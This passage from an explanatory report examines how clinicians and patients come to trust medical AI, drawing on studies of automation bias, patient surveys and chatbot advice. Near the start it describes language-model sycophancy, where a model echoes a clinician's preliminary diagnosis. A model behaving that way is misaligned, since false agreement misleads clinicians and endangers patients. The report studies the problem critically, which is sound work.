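If the score had been low, it would have confirmed the doctor's first impression, and she would probably have sent the man home at once. Eight of the 11 cardiologists saw this kind of confirmation as a benefit of ARGUS. Such confirmation is useful if the program could easily have given a different score.

A chatbot may be less likely to disagree with a doctor, because she can tell it what she thinks. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) warns that a clinician's preliminary diagnosis can steer a language model towards a wrong answer, and that the model's confident wording may then seem to confirm the diagnosis. If a model would repeat her suggestion whether or not it was right, its agreement should leave her estimate at 10%. The paper proposes that clinicians first describe the case neutrally and record their own judgment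 and the model's separately, but says this idea still needs testing. The sepsis program doesn't require the doctor to enter her opinion, but her opinion could still influence the result if the program used her notes or the tests she had ordered.

### When the program disagrees

When an AI recommendation contradicts a clinician's first impression, she has to decide which to believe. In an early and still widely cited experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed physicians X-rays together with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it had the AI label, while physicians with less experience of reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate under either label, even among the radiologists.

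The preference for human advice reversed in a follow-up experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), in which physicians rated advice higher when they thought it came from an AI. They were most accurate when the supposed AI advice came with a mark on the image, and those with less expertise benefited considerably. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment can't show whether the marks would also have made wrong advice more convincing.

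*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of the research, covers 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice. These studies often found that incorrect advice reduced accuracy, as it also did for radiologists reading mammograms. But clinicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with correct ones, and experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to be misled. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment with 223 dermatologists, participants mostly relied on themselves but relied more on the AI when it was right.

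### Lower trust without rejection

A doctor can sense that something is wrong with a recommendation and still accept it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 health professionals 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust, and then learned whether it had been correct. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one.

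| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected or no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 568 | 112 | 680 |
| Incorrect | 374 | 374 | 748 |

Participants made the right decision about 66% of the time. They would have been right 48% of the time if they had accepted everything and 52% if they had rejected everything, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. (Half of the participants had a 45-second limit, and Choudhury and colleagues counted their 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones.)

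On a seven-point scale, participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones, before they knew which were wrong. In one of the two series of patients, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 when the first wrong recommendation appeared, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted it.

One explanation is that people accept any recommendation they trust enough. If a nurse accepts every recommendation whose trustworthiness she rates at 4 or higher, and she rates a correct one 5.2 and a wrong one 4.4, she will accept both. Another is that participants had no better diagnosis of their own and, like the operators in the juice plant, chose whichever option they doubted less.

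In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants trusted the AI about half a point less on cases they found harder to diagnose. In an exploratory analysis, the gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was also smaller on those cases, so participants seem to have been worse at spotting errors where they most needed to. The researchers did not test how difficulty related to acceptance, so their results don't show that participants rejected more advice on hard cases.

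The study is a pilot, and several of its features limit what it can show about doctors. Of the 68 participants, 59 were nurses, who don't ordinarily make all the diagnoses in primary care or prescribe treatment independently, and the researchers did not verify anyone's profession. ChatGPT drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as its reference, and one physician approved them. The AI was wrong more than half the time, which would be unusual for a program that a hospital had chosen to install. Participants decided whether to accept each recommendation before rating it on the same screen, and one of the three ratings in the trust score was how likely they were to act on it. Some people may have adjusted their ratings to match their decisions, which would make the gap between trust and behaviour look smaller than it is.

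### Responsibility, colleagues and approval

The doctor now thinks the man may well have sepsis, but isn't sure. She could phone a senior colleague for a second opinion. If she acts on the program's score without calling, she is relying on it in place of the colleague's opinion. Whether she calls depends partly on how accurate she thinks the score is, and partly on who will be held responsible for a mistake.

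Ten of the 11 cardiologists told Drogt and colleagues that the clinician should stay fully responsible for the decision, though some found this unfair when nobody can see how an algorithm reached its result. One argued that if a hospital required one action for scores above 6 and another for scores below, cardiologists would have no choice and the hospital could no longer hold them responsible. Such a rule could make doctors follow a score they don't believe, while full responsibility could make them ignore a good score they can't explain to a patient's family.

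Surveys confirm that clinicians worry about liability. *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that health professionals in Saudi Arabia were more concerned about diagnostic errors and legal responsibility than about losing their jobs. About 72% were willing to use AI, but only 37% thought their organisation provided enough resources and support for it. The US clinicians Shamszare and Choudhury surveyed wanted official protocols and some form of shared responsibility. These answers don't show how much a change in liability would affect what clinicians do with a recommendation.

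Colleagues can influence the decision even if they know nothing about the program's accuracy. Five of the cardiologists said it would be important to them that colleagues trusted and used ARGUS. This is an example of Luhmann's "trust in trust", and Drogt and colleagues notice a paradox in it, since somebody has to use the tool before its use can reassure anyone else. Concern about colleagues' opinions can also discourage physicians from using a program, because they may fear looking less competent if they seem to need help with a diagnosis. Early research found that people did judge such doctors more harshly, although more recent research has found the opposite.

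It is less clear whether colleagues matter more than managers. Cicin and Gürkan (2026), in *How physicians embrace AI*, surveyed 414 physicians in Türkiye and found that trust linked what they thought others expected of them to their intention to use AI. The researchers dropped a question about support from top management because the answers fit poorly with those to the other questions about social pressure, and they took this as a sign that peers influence physicians more than the hierarchy does. But the poor fit shows only that physicians answered this question differently from the others. Management support could still have a strong effect of its own. The meta-analysis gives some reason to think so, since facilitating conditions and social influence both had a correlation of 0.66 with intention.

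A hospital's approval of a sepsis program is evidence of its accuracy only if the hospital tested it on patients like the doctor's own. Otherwise, the doctor learns mainly that she won't get into trouble for using it. Her own experience with the program could eventually replace the approval as her reason to trust it. An engineer quoted in *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) compares AI to scanners, which doctors now trust even though they can't check each image against the inside of the patient's body. The comparison is too favorable to the sepsis program, because surgeons often do see afterwards whether a scan was right.

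The doctor has options besides following or rejecting the recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study of intensive care clinicians who often accepted parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected other parts or delayed acting. She might keep the man in the department, take blood cultures and examine him again in an hour. If she asks a colleague after all, it would help to describe the patient before mentioning the score, because a colleague who hears the score first may just repeat the program's assessment.

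### Clinicians' own tolerance of uncertainty

Two doctors who trust an AI program equally might still respond differently to its recommendation because one has a lower tolerance for uncertainty. Researchers have measured this trait in physicians for years. *Regret and Therapeutic Decisions in Multiple Sclerosis Care* describes a short test in which physicians rate five statements, such as "I usually feel anxious when I am not sure of the diagnosis". Earlier studies linked low tolerance to greater use of medical resources, calling patients back for more tests, and treatment inertia, the failure to change treatment when the patient's condition calls for it.

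Those studies did not involve AI, and there is little direct evidence on whether tolerance of uncertainty affects reliance on AI. The effect could go either way. A doctor who tolerates uncertainty poorly might accept the score because it settles the matter, or she might order more tests because she is now unsure about the score as well. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the German version of the Physicians' Reaction to Uncertainty* notes that AI brings uncertainties of its own, about the model and the data behind it. The five statements also mostly measure how uneasy uncertainty makes physicians feel, and a physician can feel very uneasy and still act sensibly.

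How a program presents its answer could matter as much as the doctor's temperament. A radiologist in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complains, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A program that always gives a definite answer may remove doubt that a doctor ought to have. The Danish psychologists used a model that did show its uncertainty, and one of them planned to spend longer on the uncertain cases.

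Some scholars think the uncertainty surrounding AI is nothing new for doctors. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025) reports their argument that physicians used aspirin successfully before anyone understood how it worked, so they need not understand an algorithm either. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a full explanation of every score. But physicians had long experience of aspirin's effects on their patients, while a doctor whose hospital installed a program last month has no such experience with it.

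*Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* describes a planned experiment with about 420 US physicians. Researchers would randomly vary the risk to a hypothetical patient, the amount of information about the AI and the certainty of its output, then ask the physicians what they would do. If participants in such an experiment also rated the five statements beforehand, researchers could see whether those who find uncertainty hardest to bear follow an uncertain recommendation more often or less often.

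## How patients decide whether to accept AI in their care

If the doctor tells the man with the fever that a program has rated his risk of sepsis as high, he must decide whether to stay for blood tests or insist on going home. He knows much less about the program than the doctor does, and he is the one who will suffer if it is wrong.

A patient could also encounter AI without his doctor. A clinic might offer him a diagnosis from a program, perhaps with no doctor in the room, or he might describe his symptoms to a chatbot at home. Each situation requires him to trust different people and lets him check different things.

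| How he encounters AI | Whom he has to trust | What he can check |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor uses it | The doctor and the hospital that chose the program | Whether she listens, examines him and explains her own view |
| A clinic offers him an AI diagnosis | The clinic, the developer and whoever approved the system | Approvals and accuracy figures, if someone shows them to him |
| He asks a chatbot | The company that runs it | Whether the answer fits what he knows and what other sources or a professional tell him |

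*Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that patients often have no direct contact with the AI. They rely on doctors to use it sensibly and may never learn that an algorithm influenced their diagnosis. Patients who don't know this have at most what Luhmann called confidence, as distinct from trust.

Patients who don't challenge an AI decision about their care may not have accepted it. Sagona and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which two families accuse the insurer UnitedHealthcare of using a faulty AI tool to deny elderly patients care they needed. The families allege that the insurer kept using the tool because it knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. If that figure is right, it probably reflects how hard it is to appeal more than how many people trusted the decision.

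Patients can't easily judge a doctor's medical performance either. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking trust in doctors more directly to how empathetic they seem, how well they communicate and how well they know the patient than to their competence. The man with the fever can observe all of this about his doctor within a few minutes, but he has no such impressions of a program he never sees.

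Most of the evidence on how patients respond to AI comes from people who only imagined being patients. They were not sick or afraid when they answered, and a bad choice had no consequences for them.

### When a doctor uses AI

Patients may care what a doctor uses AI for and when she looks at its output. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, tested how both affect trust in two online experiments in Germany. Participants read about four visits to an eye doctor and imagined being the patient. In some versions, the doctor used no AI. In others, she used "descriptive" AI, which highlighted features in images of the retina, or "diagnostic" AI, which also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

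In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 on a seven-point scale without AI, 5.37 with descriptive AI and 5.00 with diagnostic AI. Participants also rated the doctor herself as less trustworthy when she used diagnostic AI (4.93, compared with 5.33 without AI). Many participants, when asked to explain their answers, worried that doctors would rely too much on the AI's suggestion. Some wanted the doctor to reach her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion.

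Schaffernak and colleagues tested this idea in the second experiment, with 570 people. The doctor now either looked at the AI's output together with the images or made her own assessment first.

| What the doctor did | Trust in her decisions | Her trustworthiness | Willingness to follow her advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| Used descriptive AI with the images | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
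| Assessed first, then used descriptive AI | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| Used diagnostic AI with the images | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| Assessed first, then used diagnostic AI | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

Diagnostic AI reduced trust only when the doctor saw its suggestion alongside the images. If she formed her own view first, participants trusted her decisions no less than those of a doctor without AI. Descriptive AI raised trust in her decisions compared with no AI, although it had not done so significantly in the first experiment.

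The participants' worry was reasonable, since experiments have often found that wrong AI advice makes clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. But a real patient usually can't see whether the doctor made her own diagnosis before reading the program's output, and if she read it before entering the room, he has only her word for that. Schaffernak and colleagues wrote the order into their story and still had to exclude 108 of 850 respondents for getting it wrong.

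The use of AI affected participants' trust more than their willingness to follow the advice, and in the first experiment it had no significant effect on that willingness. One reason may be that every story ended with a worrying result and a recommendation to act on it, so following the advice was the cautious choice even for someone who doubted how the doctor had reached it. Participants were about 25 years old on average, and most combined a job with part-time study. An older patient who actually has glaucoma might react differently.

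People may judge a doctor more harshly for using AI if they know little else about her. HealthDay's *Survey Reveals Public Has Negative Perceptions of Physicians Using AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Moritz Reis and colleagues asked 1,276 adults to rate family doctors from fictitious advertisements. Halsey's *Clinicians Who Tout Use of AI Risk Undermining Patient Trust, Study Finds* (2025) reports that participants considered doctors who mentioned AI less competent, trustworthy and empathetic. They were also less willing to book an appointment, even if the doctor used AI only for administration.

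This seems to conflict with the finding that descriptive AI didn't harm trust, but readers of an advertisement don't see the doctor examine anyone or reach her own conclusion. They may also have been reacting to her decision to promote herself with AI.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

When an AI and a clinician disagree, patients have to decide which to believe. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a lung cancer screening scan had shown a small nodule. Low risk meant a 1–2% chance of cancer and a repeat scan in six months, while medium risk meant a 5–15% chance and a more detailed scan immediately. The participants then chose between waiting and having the immediate scan.

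| Assessment they read | Chose the immediate scan | Followed the radiologist | Rating of the radiologist (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: low risk | 37.0% | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| Radiologist and AI: low risk | 36.7% | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| Radiologist: low risk; AI: medium risk | 52.1% | 47.9% | 6.82 |
| Radiologist: medium risk; AI: low risk | 64.5% | 64.5% | 7.58 |

Madanay and colleagues found that participants agreed less with a radiologist's recommendation when she recommended less testing than the AI (4.01 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.57 for the radiologist alone). They also gave her a lower rating and were less likely to recommend her to friends. None of these measures fell when she recommended more testing than the AI. The study measured agreement and satisfaction rather than trust itself, but the lower ratings suggest that participants also thought less of her as a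 doctor.

The radiologist's opinion still counted for more than the AI's. When only the radiologist saw a medium risk, 64.5% of people chose the immediate scan, compared with 52% when only the AI did. People mainly seem to have leaned towards the opinion that called for more caution, and 37% wanted the immediate scan even when neither the radiologist nor the AI recommended it.

It is understandable that participants wanted another scan. Suppose a patient gives the radiologist's estimate three times as much weight as the AI's. If he takes the middle of each range, he will put his risk of cancer at (3 × 1.5% + 10%)/4, or about 3.6%, more than twice the radiologist's figure. Rating the radiologist lower is harder to justify, because the participants never learned which estimate was right.

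Participants' general attitudes to medical care also affected their responses. About 40% were "maximizers", who tend to want everything possible done, and they disagreed especially strongly with the radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI. Another 19% were "minimizers", who prefer to avoid unnecessary care, but they did not agree with her significantly more than people in the middle did.

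A disagreement can also end with the AI exposing the expert's mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan their university courses with a simulated adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the error. Everyone ended up with a correct schedule. People trusted the adviser less after an error, but they did not trust the AI more for catching it.

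Choosing courses is much less risky than treating cancer, which is partly why Kim and colleagues used it. If patients react the same way, a doctor who admits that a program caught her oversight will lose some of their trust, and the program will gain none. She would then have a reason not to mention the correction, even though it helped the patient.

### When a clinic offers an AI diagnosis

Some programs already make a diagnosis on their own. Bracic and colleagues mention one, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that lets a technician diagnose diabetic eye disease without an eye doctor. A patient who lives far from a specialist might have to choose between this program and a long wait.

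The influential paper *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) argued that people might refuse AI because they fear "uniqueness neglect", meaning that an algorithm will take less account of their particular circumstances than a human doctor would. The man with the fever might worry, for instance, that a program won't account for his habit of complaining only when he feels terrible.

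*Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes findings by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40% for one by a human. Signing up is closer to a real choice than rating an imagined visit. Most people preferred a human even when that meant a higher risk of misdiagnosis, but they were more willing to choose AI if a doctor made the final decision.

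Later research supports the explanation only in part. Schaffernak and colleagues review some experiments in which patients accepted a doctor who used AI as readily as one who didn't, and others in which patients trusted the doctor who used AI less. In their first experiment, worry about uniqueness neglect averaged 2.96 on a seven-point scale without AI and 3.24 with diagnostic AI. The difference was significant only when they excluded people who had misread which kind of support the doctor used. In their second experiment, the average was 2.93 without AI and 3.46 when the doctor looked at the AI's suggested diagnosis together with the images.

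Most of the worry therefore existed without any AI, and participants presumably felt it about doctors too. It can even be a reason to prefer AI. Bracic and colleagues cite a study by Frank and colleagues in which people were more likely to prefer an AI diagnosis if they trusted AI and thought that clinicians would overlook what was unique about them. A patient who has had several rushed appointments may not expect a human to pay more attention than an AI would.

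### What would make the offer acceptable

Bracic and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,000 US adults between December 2024 and January 2025 to compare what matters to patients. Participants imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a clinic would photograph the rash and an AI model would give an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

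The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits: the AI's performance, the presence of a clinician, the data used to train the AI, and separate approvals by the FDA, the Mayo Clinic (a well-known US medical centre) and the local hospital. This let them estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a visit, averaged over the other features.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
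|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
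| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 points |

Trust followed much the same pattern as choice. According to Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, a diagnosis from an AI better than a specialist scored 0.68 points higher on the five-point trust scale than one from an AI worse than a general practitioner.

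Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but this depends partly on how bad the worst option was. Few clinics would knowingly offer an AI worse than a general practitioner. If a clinic's AI is already as good as one, having a clinician present would persuade more patients (18.4 points) than improving the AI until it beats a specialist (32.5 − 19.1 = 13.4 points).

Local certification had the smallest effect, although a test in the patient's own hospital may be the best evidence of whether the AI works there. People may not know this, or they may doubt that a hospital will be strict with a program it wants to use. They also responded no differently to an AI trained mostly on data from white, wealthy men than to one whose training data nobody described. Perhaps they expected the worst when they had no information, or didn't see why the data mattered for a rash.

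The participants had to choose between two visits that both used AI, so the experiment can't show how many would refuse AI altogether. It also presented every feature as fact. Real patients rarely hear how well a program performs and can't test a claim that it beats specialists. They would have to trust whoever made the claim, so performance might matter less to them than it did to the participants.

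*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu et al., 2026) tested how information about an AI device affects people's trust in it and their intention to use it. Learning that a regulator had approved the device raised the odds that people intended to use it by a factor of 1.73. If half would otherwise have intended to use it, this would increase the share to about 63%. Approval also made people less likely to want a second opinion. It did not clearly raise their trust in the device's results, however, while information about high performance raised both trust and intention. People may see approval as a sign that a device is safe enough to try without expecting its answers to be right.

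Accuracy figures can help patients only if patients understand them. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, a study of labels that describe medical AI to patients, one participant said she probably wouldn't trust a technology that was less than 75% accurate. Others wanted to know what would happen when it was wrong, which is often the better question. For example, if one in 100 people with a rash has scabies, a program that always answers "not scabies" is right 99% of the time but misses every case.

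### How much the type of care matters

For *Trust and Acceptance Challenges in the Adoption of AI Applications*, Kauttonen, Rousi and Alamäki (2025) surveyed 1,100 people in Finland in May 2023 about eight uses of AI. Each person said how much they would trust five of these systems and whether they would use them given the chance.

People most readily accepted systems that monitored their activity, diet or general health from outside the body. They were less willing to accept a robot surgeon or a bioelectronic system that both monitors and adjusts the body, and least willing to accept a robot nurse, a mental health system or a menstrual cycle tracker.

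Physical danger does not explain this order, since a robot surgeon can do far more harm than a menstrual tracker. Kauttonen and colleagues also considered psychological and social vulnerability, which might explain the reluctance about AI for mental health. They suggest people might have wanted company and empathy from a nurse but cared more about accuracy in a surgeon. People were also most willing to share personal data with the robot surgeon, perhaps because they thought it would need the data to operate safely.

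But the differences were small, about half a step on the answer scale. A person's general attitude to technology predicted their answers better than the type of care did. Kauttonen and colleagues did not measure perceived risk directly, so they could only infer it from the kind of system. Their statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in the answers of people it had not been trained on.

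Trust and intention to use had a correlation of 0.81. As with clinicians, the correlation is this high partly because the same questionnaire measured both. None of the participants had to undergo surgery, and a patient about to do so might care much more about the difference between a surgeon and a step counter.

### Asking a chatbot alone

Many people already choose to ask AI chatbots about their health. For *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people in August 2025, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, and found that 52 (45%) had used a chatbot for medical advice. The participants belonged to an online testing panel, so the share in the general population could be quite different.

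Someone who asks a chatbot can reread its answer, which he can't do with a sepsis score. But no doctor has examined him, and he has to judge for himself whether the answer is right.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

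In one experiment, 98 people tried to say whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer to a medical question. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Another 96 people, who didn't know the source of the answers, rated the AI's high-accuracy answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and its low-accuracy answers as about as good as the doctors'. They also said they would follow the low-accuracy advice about as readily as a doctor's, even though some of it could have harmed them or led them to seek care they didn't need.

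These results are worrying but need some qualification. An answer went into the low-accuracy group if three of the four physicians rated it "maybe", even if none called it wrong. The doctors' answers were also short and sometimes clumsily written, and people in the first experiment found them harder to understand than the AI's. The model is now old, so its rate of low-accuracy answers is a poor guide to current chatbots. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, found occasional inaccuracies but few major harmful errors in the AI answers that researchers had examined.

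In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, people were better at recognizing bad advice. They read 15 chatbot answers, ten accurate and five inaccurate, about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Participants agreed that the advice was accurate in 75% of responses to the accurate answers and 23% of responses to the inaccurate ones. They trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale. Age, confidence in understanding health information and experience with chatbots made no significant difference.

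They were more likely to accept wrong advice about some serious symptoms. 27% accepted it about chest pain and 36% about a headache with disturbed vision, compared with 11% about heartburn. The figure for a child's fever was 17%, so seriousness can't be the whole explanation.

The two studies' results probably differ because participants saw different kinds of mistakes. Shekar and colleagues used errors the model had made while trying to answer correctly. Denecke and Gabarron instructed an AI to write inaccurate answers, which may have been easier to spot. They also judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without asking a clinician, and showed everyone the answers in the same order.

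Even their more favourable figures show how hard it is to use a good chatbot well. Suppose that 90 of every 100 answers are accurate. At the rates in the survey, a user would believe about 68 of the accurate answers and two of the ten inaccurate ones. Of the answers he believed, 97% would be right, compared with 90% if he believed everything. But he would doubt or reject 22 accurate answers to avoid eight inaccurate ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm, since following bad advice about chest pain could kill him, while ignoring good advice about heartburn may mean a few uncomfortable nights.

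Chatbots often come with a warning that they can't replace a doctor. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, these warnings did not consistently make people more likely to say they would seek a second opinion. The chatbot's tone made little difference either, since participants generally found it confident even when its wording was tentative. Believing that a doctor was involved seems to matter more. In an experiment by Shekar and colleagues, people trusted the AI's accurate answers more when they thought a doctor had given them.

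All these participants judged advice about somebody else's symptoms and only said what they would do. There is much less evidence about what people do with advice they sought themselves. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism, a form of poisoning, after following advice on eating less salt. One case shows that such harm is possible but not how common it is.

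A professional could catch some of these errors if patients brought the advice to an appointment. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (2026) reports a survey of 115 patients and relatives. Only seven considered health information from AI more trustworthy than traditional sources, yet 90 of the 115 had not discussed such information with a health professional. Of the 23 who had, 14 described the professional as supportive and nine as sceptical.

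## When trust exceeds what the system can do

The ChatGPT user who was hospitalized after following its advice on salt probably trusted it too much. Clinicians make similar mistakes with the programs they use at work, and researchers have studied those mistakes more closely. Overtrust is an attitude, but most of the research is about behaviour, especially automation bias, giving automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants.

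### Commission, omission and complacency

A commission error is acting on wrong advice despite information that contradicts it. The doctor makes one if she starts antibiotics because the sepsis program gives a high score to a man whose examination and blood tests both point to a virus. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when no alert appears and she sends a septic patient home. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes both errors as involving a shift of responsibility from the clinician to the algorithm.

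Complacency is reduced monitoring. A complacent doctor no longer looks at the evidence that would show whether the program is right. This makes omission errors more likely, but people can also make commission errors while looking at contrary evidence, because they discount it or don't take it in.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave an early demonstration of this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half of them had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. The computer was meant to reduce human error, but the students who used it made more errors than those who flew without it. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), their response rates were far lower than those of students who relied on their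 instruments alone. Students in a simulator have little training and face no real danger, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what pilots would do.

### A long run of correct output

A long run of correct results is weak evidence about rare failures, even though people who have seen one expect the program to be right again and it usually is. A program that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a hospital runs such a program on 20,000 patients a year, it will make about 200 errors a year. Each correct result also makes the next check seem less worthwhile, so a doctor may have stopped checking by the time an error comes.

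The best-known medical evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

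| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists. The figures probably exaggerate the harm from wrong advice, though, because they compare it with correct advice. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the readers, and the table doesn't show how they would have done with no suggestion. The simulated AI was also wrong far more often than the systems hospitals use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Because everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much that run contributed without a second group that saw a wrong suggestion at the start.

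### Competing tasks

A doctor with eight patients has to decide whom to watch. If a usually reliable program is monitoring one of them for sepsis, it makes sense for her to spend more time with the other seven. She is then complacent about that patient in the sense that she monitors him less, and she will be slow to notice if the program misses something.

Hospitals often count on clinicians to catch an AI system's mistakes, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. In a few, reliance on AI was associated with automation bias, particularly when clinicians were short of time or found the AI's explanation very reassuring.

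Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors when using the automation. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable of their own accord were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this difference only after the experiment, and those pilots may just have been more careful in general. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there, so asking people afterwards whether they checked is unreliable.

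An AI system can also compete for its user's attention. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong.

The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. Both results can be true, because an AI can make readers worse at catching the cancers it misses and still help them find more cancers overall. Suppose an AI misses ten of every 100 cancers, and readers who use it find 32 percentage points fewer of those ten. They would miss about three more cancers than they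 would without the AI, but they would still find more in total if it helped them find four more of the other 90.

### Trust carried to another function or patient group

People who have seen a system do one thing well tend to expect it to do other things well, as participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment did with the all-purpose assistant. In medicine, the benefits of AI vary widely by task. Sánchez reports that AI support in colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a trial with 50 physicians who worked through complex written cases, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital that saw the gains in colonoscopy and expected AI to improve its doctors' diagnostic reasoning too would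 have been disappointed.

Trust can also carry over from one group of patients to another. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm recommended too few Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues audited it with the records of 49,618 patients and estimated that a direct measure of illness would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, so a doctor who looked up its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Her trust, though justified for predicting costs, would have exceeded the algorithm's ability to identify the patients who needed extra care.

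A program that works equally well in every patient can still deserve less trust where the disease is rarer. The sepsis program described earlier flags 80% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who don't. In an emergency department where 10% of patients have sepsis, its high scores are right 47% of the time. On a ward where 1% have it, the program correctly flags eight in every 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 99, so a high score is right only about 7% of the time. A doctor who moves from the department to the ward and trusts the program as much as before will treat many people who don't need it.

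### Errors that nobody sees

Experience can correct overtrust only if people find out about errors. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis program made by the software company Epic before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

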